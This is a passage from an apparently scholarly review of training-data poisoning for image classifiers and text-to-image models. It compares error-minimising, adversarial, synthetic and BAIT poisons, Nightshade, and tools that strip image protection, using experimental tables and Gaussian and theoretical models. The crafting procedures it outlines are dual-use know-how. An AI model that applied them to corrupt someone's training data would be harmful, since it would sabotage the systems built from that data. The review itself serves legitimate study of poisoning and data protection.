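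Still, the poison may have been weak because the attack usually failed. Adversarial training is meant to make a model hard to fool, and Fowl and colleagues do not report how often PGD succeeded against their robust model. If that model still classified most of the perturbed images correctly, they would make weak poisons under almost any account. The result is also compatible with the boundary account, because adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images, so fewer perturbations within the budget cross it. One could test whether low attack success explains the result by keeping only the images that fooled the robust model and comparing them with the same number of ordinary poisons. If a victim trained on the first set still did well on clean images, that would show that low attack success was not the main reason.

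The shortcut explanation also fits, because a slight change to a dog's ears is probably a poorer cue than a faint, regular pattern. A robust crafting procedure can still produce a strong poison. In *When Priors Backfire*, robust error-minimising noise, which is crafted using adversarial training, left a ResNet-18 with 15.18% accuracy. Like other error-minimising noise, it does not need to move an image towards another class.

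### Victims that start from pretrained weights

The victims so far have started from random parameters. Many people instead download a model already trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own data. *When Priors Backfire* tests poisons on such victims. It takes a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, fits it with a last layer for ten classes, and fine-tunes all its layers on CIFAR-10 images perturbed at 8/255. Fine-tuning on clean images in the same way gave 84.10% accuracy.

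The paper also tests models pretrained on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The last row shows the results for BAIT, the paper's own method.

| Poison | Random start | Pretrained on SVHN | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 28.33 | 48.58 | 61.82 |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18 | 37.91 | 60.88 | 74.46 |
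| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67 | 49.00 | 82.26 | 82.72 |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.54 | 38.53 | 60.64 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25 | 15.55 | 27.05 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 9.75 | 20.58 | 14.40 |

Pretraining weakens every earlier poison and makes one almost harmless. Pretraining on house numbers (SVHN) helps less than pretraining on photographs of animals and objects, although part of this gap may exist without any poison, since the paper gives no clean baseline for the SVHN and CIFAR-100 models. In another test, clean accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the ImageNet-pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones.

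The shortcut explanation accounts for this well. A randomly initialised network has to learn features for fur, wheels and wings from scratch, but it can easily use an artificial pattern to predict the label. A pretrained network already has useful features for ordinary photographs, so it can easily use the visible content too. The training records are consistent with this explanation. On error-minimising poison, the parameters of a randomly initialised network changed little, but those of a pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean data, and the pretrained network's training and test accuracy rose together.

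To test whether the poisons failed only because their crafting models had not been pretrained, the researchers remade three of them with pretrained crafting models. This made the robust error-minimising poison more effective, lowering accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%, but made little difference to the other two.

BAIT does more damage because its perturbations override the content of the image. It optimises one perturbation per class so that a pretrained model predicts that class when the perturbation is added to images of other classes. For example, the "dog" perturbation is meant to make the model classify a ship, a frog or a truck as a dog. The dog images are then published with this perturbation and the label "dog".

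BAIT's success is better evidence for shortcuts than for mislabelled features, although the paper's description of the method as binding perturbations to incorrect targets sounds like the mislabelled-features explanation. The incorrect labels appear only during crafting. In the finished training set, the pattern on a dog image points towards "dog", whereas a class-targeted adversarial poison would push the image towards another class. If BAIT's patterns consisted mainly of features that real dogs have, a victim model that relied on them should also recognise clean dogs, yet overall accuracy stays close to chance.

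### Poisons built for wider transfer

Other researchers have tried to make poisons that work across data sets and training methods. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that error-minimising poisons designed for training with labels lose almost all their effect when the victim trains without labels. Both the shortcut and the mislabelled-features explanations predict this, because both depend on a link between the perturbation and the label. A general mismatch between perturbed and clean images should do harm with or without labels. However, adversarial poisons might behave differently from error-minimising ones.

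In *One for All*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier perturbations for working only on one data set or only where the labels stay consistent. They propose a single generator that can perturb many kinds of images. This wider coverage seems to make the perturbations weaker, at least in the tests in *When Priors Backfire*. There, a randomly initialised ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images still reached 41.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far higher than with the other methods.

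Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, also report that most existing perturbations become much weaker on unseen data or tasks. Their generator learns to align each perturbation directly with a class label, so the perturbation depends less on what the picture shows. They say this lets the generator work regardless of the data's distribution. Such a poison transfers because it is a cue that can be added to other images, so its success on a new data set need not involve any feature that natural images share.

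A cue that transfers between models can still work poorly against a pretrained one. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) reran the versatile generator on CIFAR-10 in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data reached only 16.58% accuracy, while an ImageNet-pretrained one reached 63.51% with its early layers frozen, meaning that their parameters were left unchanged during fine-tuning.

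Clean accuracy depends heavily on which layers stay frozen. With autoregressive noise, a synthetic pattern, freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 79.27% clean accuracy, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretrained early layers filtering out the perturbations. These layers respond mainly to the coarse, low-frequency structure of natural images, and the perturbations have relatively more of their energy in finer detail. To test this, they measured the relative change in each layer's features, much as Liao and colleagues had done for adversarial examples. The change grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on the poisons, but stayed small in pretrained networks with frozen early layers.

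Freezing complicates the comparison because a frozen layer cannot learn to detect the perturbation. A further experiment supports the filtering account more directly. Wang and colleagues added classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which pushed those layers to extract class information. As they gave these classifiers more weight, accuracy under error-minimising poison rose from 66.47% to 80.57%.

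Their own method trains the perturbations to get past the filter by keeping the early-layer features of perturbed images statistically similar to those that a fixed reference network computes from clean images. This reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to 32.96%, about half its accuracy under the versatile generator. The method did much more damage to a victim trained from scratch, whose accuracy fell to 12.34%.

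Neither of these comparisons of pretrained victims includes the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues. Testing them would be useful because non-robust features occur in natural images, so a pretrained network should already respond to them. Adversarial poisons might therefore pass through pretrained layers more easily than artificial patterns do. But the network would also recognise the visible dog, which predicts the label "dog" just as well, so it is unclear from the feature account whether the network would use the dog or the perturbation.

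### Nightshade

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures, and the captions act much like labels. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, first poisoned such models with mismatched pairs, such as photographs of cats with captions about dogs. With 500 to 1,000 of these pairs in the training data, a model asked for a dog would draw a cat. The Nightshade attack instead takes a picture that matches its caption and perturbs it towards another concept in the feature space of an available model, while people still see the original subject. About 100 such images were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion SDXL drew for a given prompt, and with 50 there was a high chance that it would draw a cow when asked for a car.

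Perturbed pictures with correct captions had the same kind of effect as ordinary pictures with wrong ones, as the mislabelled-features explanation would suggest. Unlike the poisons in most CIFAR-10 experiments, they also worked when a large majority of the training images were clean. Shan and colleagues attribute this partly to any one concept appearing in only a small share of training pictures, about 0.1% for dogs. They add that clean pictures of a concept vary so much in caption and composition that their effects on the model partly cancel, whereas the poisons avoid this. The difference between the clean pictures and the poisons resembles that between random and systematic label noise.

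Later work has made such protection less dependable. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a tool by Foerster and colleagues that trains a network to reconstruct the perturbation from a protected picture and then subtracts it. LightShed works on Nightshade-like perturbations, even after moderate processing of the image, apparently because their structure is regular. This is a problem for protectors because the regularity that lets one model learn a perturbation may also help another model remove it.

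In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), LightShed failed to remove Mist, another tool for protecting artwork. The paper also compared LightShed with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not built for this task. In 87% to 100% of image pairs, most participants judged that GPT-4o's results matched the intended concept better than LightShed's.

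## Evidence from poisons without wrong-class features

Some poisons push images towards their correct class, and others add patterns that belong to no class. Many of them reduce accuracy on clean inputs as much as adversarial poisons do. The mislabelled-features explanation cannot account for this, because a network that learns dog features from images labelled "dog" has learned a correct association. Either different poisons work in different ways, or the wrong-class features in adversarial poisons matter less than some property that all these poisons share.

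### Error-minimising poisons

Huang and colleagues designed the best-known poison of this kind. They look for perturbations that make each image as easy as possible to fit under its own label:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [minimum over δᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)]

Unlike the victim and the poisoner in the two-level problem, the network and the perturbations here both lower the same loss, so the poisoner can improve them in turn:

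1. Start with an untrained network and train it for a few steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Hold the network fixed and run PGD on each image in the direction that lowers the loss on its own label: δ ← clip(δ − α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε).
3. Return to step 1, and stop when the network's error rate on the perturbed images falls below a set threshold.

The update in step 2 differs from that of an untargeted adversarial poison only in its minus sign. Huang and colleagues keep the training in step 1 short because a fully trained network would already recognise most dogs by their visible features, leaving the perturbation little loss to remove.

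Another version of the poison uses one perturbation per class, which accumulates changes from many images of that class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 19.93% clean accuracy with one perturbation per image and 16.42% with one per class. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 12.20% and 2.70%.

A network trained on data in which only the bird images were perturbed mistook many clean birds for other things but hardly ever mistook other things for birds. A shortcut would produce this result, because a network that identifies birds by the noise would lack its cue for "bird" when shown a clean one and would put it in another class.

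The same test is less informative about adversarial poisons. Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the aeroplanes and found that error-minimising noise reduced accuracy on clean aeroplanes from 95.9% to 2.2%, while adversarial noise reduced it to 0.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 95% in both cases. Even if the perturbed aeroplanes contained features of another class, the network also trained on correctly labelled clean images of that class, so it was unlikely to misclassify them.

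### Tao and colleagues' five perturbations

Tao and colleagues compared perturbations that differ in direction and in whether all images in a class share one pattern. For each type, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed at ε = 8/255. The same network reached 94.62% accuracy when trained on clean images.

| Perturbation | How it is made | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | One per image, towards a chosen other class | 15.70 |
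| Hypocritical | One per image, towards the image's own class | 61.35 |
| Universal adversarial | One per class, towards a chosen other class | 9.40 |
| Universal hypocritical | One per class, towards that class itself | 13.58 |
| Universal random | One random pattern per class | 10.12 |

The adversarial perturbation is a class-targeted poison like that of Fowl and colleagues. Tao and colleagues call perturbations towards the correct class "hypocritical" because they help the model used to craft them but harm the model trained on them. They computed all the perturbations except the random patterns against a model trained on clean images.

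Pushing images towards another class instead of their own lowers clean accuracy by almost 46 points when each image has its own perturbation, but by only about 4 points when all images of a class share a pattern.

A perturbation whose direction is harmless can still do damage if all the images in a class share it. Sharing lowers accuracy by almost 48 points when the perturbation points towards the correct class, but by only about 6 when it points towards another class. The effect is larger still for random noise. Accuracy is 10.12% here with shared noise, whereas Fowl and colleagues measured 90.52% with separate noise for each image. A pattern shared by a whole class is such a reliable cue that its content hardly matters.

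The 46-point gap is the best evidence in this experiment for the mislabelled-features explanation. Tao and colleagues used the same method, crafting model and budget for both kinds of per-image perturbation and changed only the target class. If clean accuracy depended only on whether the perturbation offered a cue, we would expect both kinds to give similar accuracy. A network that learns to recognise dogs by strengthened dog features can still use those features on clean dogs, but one that learns to recognise them by ship features cannot.

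Some of the gap could come from a difference in how regular the cues are. The crafting model already classified most images correctly, so their loss was close to zero before PGD began. PGD therefore had less loss to reduce when searching for a hypocritical perturbation, and may have produced a less regular cue.

The hypocritical perturbation still lowers the network's accuracy by 33 points, which mislabelled features cannot explain. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance. The perturbation strengthens fragile features of the correct class, so the network gives them too much weight and does badly on clean images, where those features are weaker. They analyse this effect in a Gaussian model, which the next section covers.

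The 9.40% accuracy for the universal adversarial pattern is weak evidence because it is only two standard deviations below chance. Without knowing which wrong answers the network gave, we can't tell whether it had swapped the classes or failed to recognise clean images.

### Two ways of pointing to the correct class

Hypocritical and error-minimising perturbations both lower the loss on an image's own label, but models trained on hypocritical ones reach 61.35% accuracy, compared with about 20% for error-minimising ones. Different groups measured these figures, but differences in training routine are unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 40 points.

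The important difference is probably the model used to craft the perturbations. Tao and colleagues used a frozen model that had learned what dogs look like from clean photographs, so a perturbation towards "dog" tends to strengthen patterns that real dogs have. Huang and colleagues started with an untrained network and trained it on the perturbed images. That network and its perturbations can converge on any pattern that makes the labels easy to predict, whether or not real dogs have it.

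A hypocritical perturbation therefore points to the correct class as a network trained on clean photographs recognises it, while an error-minimising perturbation points to whatever the crafting network has learned to associate with the label. The refitting experiment described earlier fits this account, because networks trained on error-minimising poisons had learned features little better than those of an untrained network.

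### Linearly separable perturbations

Yu and colleagues found a very simple correlation between per-image noise and the label, although Huang and colleagues had thought there was no explicit one because every image has a different perturbation. Yu and colleagues took the perturbations without the photographs and gave each the label of its image. A linear classifier correctly fitted all the error-minimising perturbations, all the class-targeted adversarial perturbations, and all those of Feng and colleagues and of NTGA. It reached 91.5% on untargeted adversarial perturbations.

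A set of examples is linearly separable if a linear classifier can assign all of them to the right classes. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs does not separate every dataset. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one fitted only 49.9% of the training labels. Separability also does not depend on ReLU, the activation function used in the crafting networks, because it remained when Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with another function.

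This led them to the shortcut explanation, since a perturbation that even a linear classifier can detect is easier to learn than the many features that distinguish real dogs.

To test whether separability itself causes the damage, Yu and colleagues built separable perturbations with no other relevant property. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it and turned these points into image perturbations. The method uses no crafting model and no photographs, so it cannot add features of another class. Generating the perturbations for ImageNet takes seconds, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. The resulting poison is the synthetic noise that left about 24% accuracy in the tests described earlier. This result shows that separable perturbations can be enough to cause the damage, but not that every poison needs them.

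### Simplicity bias

The shortcut explanation relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to neglect useful features once it has an easier cue. Tao and colleagues illustrate this bias with a two-class data set by Shah and colleagues. Each image is a handwritten digit placed above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half is enough to predict the label.

A VGG-16 trained on these images reached 99.9% accuracy. When the digits were random, its accuracy fell to 49.1%, about chance, even though the photographs still showed the right answer. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 did the same. The networks had learned almost nothing from the photographs that they could use independently of the digits.

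A digit is much easier to see than a perturbation of eight levels, so this result does not show that networks also favour faint cues. The per-class random noise is better evidence for that, but in a further test with a different kind of perturbation budget, Tao and colleagues found that random patterns did not work against a DenseNet-121. They suggest that this architecture has little bias towards random patterns. The same architecture relied on the digits rather than the photographs, so which cues count as simple seems to depend on the network.

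### How quickly networks learn a poison

If a network relies on a perturbation because it is easy to learn, then a more easily learned poison should leave less time for learning from the photographs. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, tested this with 25 poisons on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each for 100 passes and recorded the first pass after which the training loss was below 0.5, along with the highest clean accuracy. Peak clean accuracy tended to be lower for poisons that the network fitted sooner.

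The table shows peak and final clean accuracy for some of these poisons, in per cent.

| Poison | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial, 10 PGD steps | 83.43 | 61.84 |
| Class-targeted adversarial, 100 PGD steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Class-targeted adversarial, 250 PGD steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 33.22 | 19.19 |
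| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Four coloured blocks, one pattern per class | 24.51 | 11.45 |

With the 250-step adversarial poison, the network classified 57.30% of clean images correctly after about eight passes, then lost nearly all of this ability. With the per-image error-minimising poison, its accuracy on clean images never rose above 33.77%. Error-minimising noise therefore seems to stop the network from learning much about the photographs, while adversarial noise lets it learn features that work on clean images and later leads it to give wrong answers.

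This counts against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, in which the network relies on the easy cue from the start. The adversarial pattern seems harder to learn than some visible features. The network may come to rely on it because, once learned, it predicts the training labels more reliably than those features do. Some dogs look like cats, but PGD adds a predictive pattern to almost every image.

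Linear separability is an imperfect guide to how quickly a convolutional network will learn a cue. Per-class random noise consists of ten fixed patterns that a linear classifier should separate easily, yet the ResNet-18 reached 66.58% before its accuracy collapsed. With four coloured blocks, which are just as separable, its accuracy peaked at 24.51%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed the blocks to exploit convolutional networks' bias towards local patterns.

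The same researchers tested whether attacks that fool more networks make stronger poisons. One attack recoloured each image, shifted its parts slightly and added a perturbation. On average, it fooled four separately trained networks on 91.13% of images, almost the same rate as the 250-step PGD attack (91.70%). But a ResNet-18 trained on the recoloured images had 80.00% clean accuracy, compared with 8.15% for one trained on the PGD images. Both explanations would predict little damage if the recolouring mostly disrupted an image's own features and did not add the same wrong-class features across a class. The researchers did not check which features the recoloured images contained.

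### Poisons that a linear classifier cannot read

Zhu and colleagues argue that linear separability cannot explain why poisons work, because some strong poisons are not linearly separable. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone and then on the complete perturbed images. The table shows the percentage of training examples the classifier fitted and the clean accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images.

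| Training data | Linear fit, perturbations alone | Linear fit, whole images | ResNet-18 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | not applicable | 47.99 | 94.45 |
| Error-minimising | 99.32 | 99.37 | 24.17 |
| NTGA | 99.94 | 95.02 | 23.11 |
| Adversarial | 86.53 | 56.96 | 11.21 |
| Autoregressive | 42.09 | 48.13 | 17.41 |

The adversarial poison does more damage than the error-minimising one, though a linear classifier fits it far less well. Much of the apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues' results comes from differences in the classifier's input. On the perturbations alone, Zhu and colleagues' 86.53% is not far from the earlier 91.5% for untargeted poisons. The figure drops to 56.96% only when the photographs are included, because their much larger variation hides the faint pattern. A victim model also trains on whole images, so this second test is closer to its situation,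 but a deep network can separate a pattern from its background in ways that a linear classifier can't.

Autoregressive noise is the clearer counterexample, since a linear classifier cannot use it to tell the classes apart even when the photographs are removed. Each class has its own rule for computing a colour value from neighbouring values, but every image starts from different random values, so two dog images share a rule but have different noise patterns. A convolutional filter can easily detect the rule because it compares neighbouring values across the whole image, whereas a linear classifier cannot because it gives each position a fixed weight.

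Other results suggest that autoregressive noise is still a shortcut for convolutional networks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested a ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive noise by adding the perturbation of a randomly chosen training image to each photograph. The network predicted the label of the image the perturbation came from 99.52% of the time. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that the noise did not harm a small fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters. It scored 56.75% after training on the noise and 56.15% after training on clean images.

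So the autoregressive result refutes the claim that shortcuts must be linear, but not the broader claim that networks rely on easy cues. If "easy" means only that the victim learned the cue, the broader claim fits any poison that works. Using it to make predictions requires a measure of ease that does not depend on the damage, such as training speed.

The swapped-perturbation test also shows that a cue need not work on other images to do damage. When robust error-minimising noise was swapped onto other images, the network predicted the perturbation's label only 17.71% of the time, yet training on this noise left just 23.24% clean accuracy in the same paper. The noise points towards the correct class, so neither wrong-class features nor a cue that transfers between images explains the damage.

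### Poisons made with a linear classifier

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* treats linearity as the key to these poisons. Its method trains a single linear classifier on the clean images and then uses it to optimise a pattern δ for each image x. The optimisation aims to make the classifier predict the image's label from δ alone and assign equal probability to every class when given the published image, x − δ.

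The method takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10 and leaves a ResNet-18 with 12.77% clean accuracy. Other architectures score between 14.05% and 20.32%. In the swapped-perturbation test, the network's prediction followed the perturbation on 96.36% of test images. A very simple crafting model can therefore produce perturbations that make a deep network fail on clean images.

This poison may still contain misleading features, because the method subtracts δ from the image instead of adding it. If δ looks like "dog" to the linear classifier, subtracting it moves the published dog away from "dog". The victim then learns to associate the reversed pattern with the label, so the natural version of the pattern in a clean dog could count against the right answer. The paper describes the victim as learning a negative correlation between δ and the label. The poison's success therefore fits the shortcut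 explanation but does not exclude a contribution from misleading features.

The paper also proposes that all these poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones, which would limit what they can learn. Its indirect measure of linearity is the accuracy lost under FGSM, the one-step attack. When half of the training images were poisoned, an FGSM attack of 1/255 reduced accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 points more than it did for networks trained only on clean data. The class-targeted adversarial poison had the largest effect.

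The FGSM result shows that poisoned networks become more sensitive to small changes, but linearity is only one possible cause. Any network that has learned to rely on faint patterns should be easier to mislead with faint patterns, even if it combines them in a very nonlinear way.

### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues propose a different common property, based on how closely the features of a poisoned image are related to those of its clean version. Let Z be the features that a network computes from a clean image and Z′ those that it computes from the poisoned version. Their mutual information is

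I(Z; Z′) = ∫ p(z, z′) log[p(z, z′) / (p(z)·p(z′))] dz dz′

The mutual information between Z and Z′ is zero if knowing Z doesn't help predict Z′, and it increases the more knowing Z helps. It is difficult to estimate for long lists of features, so Zhu and colleagues reduce the features to single numbers in many random ways, estimate the mutual information each time and average the results. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.7122 with clean training data, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with error-minimising poison and 0.5871 with adversarial poison.

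Across ten kinds of perturbation, those that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the ten include harmless random noise, which ranks last on both measures, and Zhu and colleagues' own poison, which they designed to reduce mutual information and which ranks first on both. Recalculating from their figures gives a correlation of 0.70 without the random noise and 0.57 without either. With only eight poisons left, 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

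An intervention gives stronger support to the mutual-information explanation. Adding a term that lowers mutual information reduced the victim's clean accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62% for the error-minimising method, and from 11.21% to 10.01% for the adversarial method. The paper's own method, which makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible, reduced it to 9.95%. However, making all dogs look alike to a network also creates an easy cue for "dog". A linear classifier fits 99.91% of the images poisoned in this way, so the shortcut explanation also predicts that the method would succeed.

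Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound under assumptions about how the features are distributed:

clean error ≤ poisoned error − 4·I(Z; Z′) + 4·H(Y) + ½·d

Here H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label, and d measures how far the two feature distributions differ. Lower mutual information raises the upper limit on the clean error, but the error does not have to rise with it. The limit also seems too loose to matter, because an error rate can't exceed 1. For ten equally common classes, 4·H(Y) is about 9.2, and the estimates of mutual information would subtract less than 3 from that.

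At first sight, a fall in mutual information favours the feature-mismatch explanation, on which clean and poisoned images have too little in common. A simple swap of classes would not cause such a fall. Suppose a feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for ships, and poisoning always reverses its sign. The clean feature still determines the poisoned one exactly, so mutual information is unchanged, although a classifier trained on the poisoned version gets every clean image wrong. This is an inference from the definition of mutual information, and Zhu and colleagues do not test it. The example suggests that a swap cannot fully explain the effect of adversarial poisons, since they also lower mutual information.

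But their estimates, which average the mutual information calculated separately within each class, can't show whether a swap also took place. Giving every dog the same ship features doesn't affect the estimate for the dog class. The estimate detects whether the differences between clean dogs survive in the poisoned versions. A network that identifies all poisoned dogs by the same cue gains little from preserving those differences, so the shortcut explanation predicts the fall at least as well as feature mismatch does.

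Comparing the positions of whole classes in feature space would be more informative. In a victim model trained on class-targeted poisons, the features of clean ships should lie close to those of poisoned dogs if the swap explanation is right, but far from those of every poisoned class if the mismatch explanation is right.

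## Evidence from mathematical models

Researchers define the features in a mathematical model, so they can reverse one kind of feature without changing anything else and then calculate the accuracy of a classifier trained on the poisoned data. No experiment on photographs can isolate one kind of feature in this way.

### A two-class Gaussian model

Tao and colleagues consider two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Every input has d + 1 features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The first feature averages y and stands for everything robust in an image. The other d features average only η·y, where η is a small number such as 0.01. In symbols,

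x = y·μ + noise, with μ = (1, η, …, η)

With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance. But the sum of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 100 for class +1 and a standard deviation of 100, which makes it as informative as the robust feature.

The poisoner may change each feature by at most 2η. This could lower the robust feature only from 1 to 0.98, so Tao and colleagues leave it alone. But a change of that size can flip the average of every weak feature from η to −η, or strengthen it to 3η. The flipped set is the model's version of an adversarial poison, in which the weak features point to the other class. The strengthened set corresponds to the hypocritical perturbations described earlier, which point to the correct class.

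### Accuracy on clean data

For data of this kind, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average and answers with the sign of the sum. A victim whose training data have averages m therefore uses sign(m·x), where m·x means multiplying matching values and adding up the products. On clean inputs of class +1, this score has an average of m·μ and a standard deviation of σ‖m‖, where ‖m‖ is the length of m. The answer is right when the score is positive, so

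clean accuracy = Φ(m·μ / (σ‖m‖))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for class −1. With σ = 1, the three training sets give:

- clean data: Φ(√(1 + dη²))
- flipped weak features: Φ((1 − dη²) / √(1 + dη²))
- strengthened weak features: Φ((1 + 3dη²) / √(1 + 9dη²))

Tao and colleagues plot these curves for η = 0.01. The percentages below come from putting the same value into the formulas. A classifier that used only the robust feature would score 84.1% in every row.

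| Number of weak features (d) | Clean training data | Flipped | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| 3,200 | 87.5 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 40,000 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 98.4 |

With 10,000 flipped features, the robust feature and the weak ones cancel exactly on clean inputs, and the victim model is right half the time. With 40,000, it is right 9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, because the weak features together outweigh the robust feature, which still indicates the correct class.

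The victim's training works correctly in this model. The same classifier scores 98.7% on new inputs with flipped features, the same score a clean-trained classifier gets on clean inputs. It has learned the best rule for its training data, but that rule is wrong for clean data. Fowl and colleagues' poisoned networks showed the same pattern.

The second and third columns also move in opposite directions. When a clean-trained classifier gains more from weak features, a poisoned one loses more from having them flipped. On this account, a poisoner can do so much damage because ordinary classifiers get much of their accuracy from weak features.

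### Strengthened features do little damage here

Tao and colleagues prove that strengthening always does harm and that flipping always does more. They note that their measurements rank the two in the same order. The sizes of the effects match much less closely. In the model, strengthening lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, at around 3,200 weak features, whereas the hypocritical perturbations lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 33 points.

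The 3.5-point limit does not depend on η or σ. Accuracy falls as the angle between m and μ grows, and at a budget of 2η, strengthening can never make that angle larger than 30 degrees. The loss comes from giving the weak features too much weight. With fewer than about 3,300 of them, the victim would be more accurate without them. Even then, all its weights have the right sign, so strengthening can never push accuracy below chance.

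A larger budget does more damage. If the poisoner could change each feature by 10η, the loss could reach about 13 points when σ = 1. Nobody has measured how the usual budget of 8/255 compares with the average strength of a non-robust feature in photographs, so overreliance may explain more of the damage than the 2η case suggests.

The model also has no artificial cues. We can add them by giving every input m extra values that average zero in clean data and letting the poisoner shift each by ε towards the label. The best classifier for the poisoned data uses these values too, and on clean inputs they contribute only noise:

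clean accuracy = Φ((1 + dη²) / √(1 + dη² + mε²))

With d = 10,000, ε = 0.02 and 40,000 extra values, accuracy falls from 92% to 68%. Adding more values brings accuracy closer to 50% but never below it, which matches the earlier results for synthetic patterns.

In the Gaussian model, noise makes every feature worth using, so the victim model always keeps some weight on the robust one. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, however, the perturbations are so regular that a network can fit nearly every label from them alone. Many classifiers then fit the training data equally well, including some that use the visible dog and some that ignore it. Which of these a network ends up with depends on how it learns, which a calculation of the best classifier leaves out.

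With 1,000 weak features, a classifier that uses only those and not the robust feature scores 62% on clean data, compared with 83% for the best classifier trained on the strengthened set. Tao and colleagues explain the severe damage from class-wide patterns by how networks learn, citing simplicity bias and "gradient starvation", in which the features a network learns first leave too little training signal for the others. The Gaussian model thus accounts well for accuracy below chance, but explaining the large damage from poisons that point to the correct class also requires an account of training.

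### From relabelled images to poisons

Tao and colleagues assume that the perturbations flip useful features. To show that adversarial perturbations contain such features, one has to derive what an attack on a trained network adds to an image. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki did this for a small network in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). They wanted to explain why networks can learn from the relabelled adversarial examples of Ilyas and colleagues, so their theorems concern images whose labels match the attack's target.

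The network has one trainable hidden layer and a fixed output layer, and it distinguishes two classes, +1 and −1. Training uses a standard loss, takes infinitely small steps and continues forever. The main assumption is that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that x·x′ is close to zero for any two different images x and x′.

Under these assumptions, Frei and colleagues had proved in 2023 that the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of a simple sum over the N training images:

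q·z, where q = Σₙ λₙyₙxₙ

The network classifies z by summing the labels of the training images, each weighted by its similarity to z and by a positive factor λₙ. The hidden layer makes the network nonlinear, but the boundary between its two classes is still flat.

The rest of the argument is short:

1. The quickest way to move an image towards a target tₙ (+1 or −1) is to add ε·tₙ·q/‖q‖, where ε now limits the length of the whole perturbation.
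2. Since q is a weighted sum of the training images, the perturbation is one too. It adds a faint mixture of images from the target class and subtracts a mixture of images from the other class.
3. The perturbed images are still nearly orthogonal if ε is small enough, so the formula of Frei and colleagues also applies to a second network trained on them.

If sₙ is the label that the second network sees and λ′ₙ are its weights, it classifies z by the sign of

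Σₙ λ′ₙsₙ(xₙ·z) + ε·(Σₙ λ′ₙsₙtₙ)·(q·z)/‖q‖

The first term comes from the visible content of the training images and the second from the perturbations. In the second term, q·z is the first network's score for z. In a relabelled set, the label equals the target, so every product sₙtₙ is +1. The perturbations then reinforce one another and push the second network towards the first network's answers, even if every label looks wrong to a person.

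Kumano and colleagues apply the formula only to relabelled data, but it also covers poisons because it depends on the labels only through their signs. In a class-targeted poison, the label is yₙ and the target is −yₙ, so the product of their signs is always −1. The perturbations reinforce one another as much as they do in relabelled data, but they push towards the opposite of the first network's answers. This is the algebraic form of the renaming argument from the relabelling section.

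| Training set | Label and target | Effect of visible content | Effect of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, random targets | Same | Mostly cancels | Towards the clean network's answers |
| Relabelled, classes swapped | Same | Away from them | Towards them |
| Class-targeted poison | Opposite | Towards them | Away from them |
| Hypocritical perturbations | Same | Towards them | Towards them |

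The last row agrees with the Gaussian model, since strengthened features give this network no reason to fail.

### Which effect wins

Kumano and colleagues obtain their strongest result for random targets. Because the labels are then random with respect to the visible content, that content's contributions to the output mostly cancel, while the perturbations' contributions add up. For a test image weakly similar to many training images, the total contribution of the perturbations outgrows that of the visible content by a factor of about √N. They conclude that with enough training images and input values, the two networks agree with a probability of at least 99.99%. The exceptions are test images that strongly resemble a few training images without weakly resembling many others. For example, if a test image is a copy of a training image, the random label on that training image can determine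 the output.

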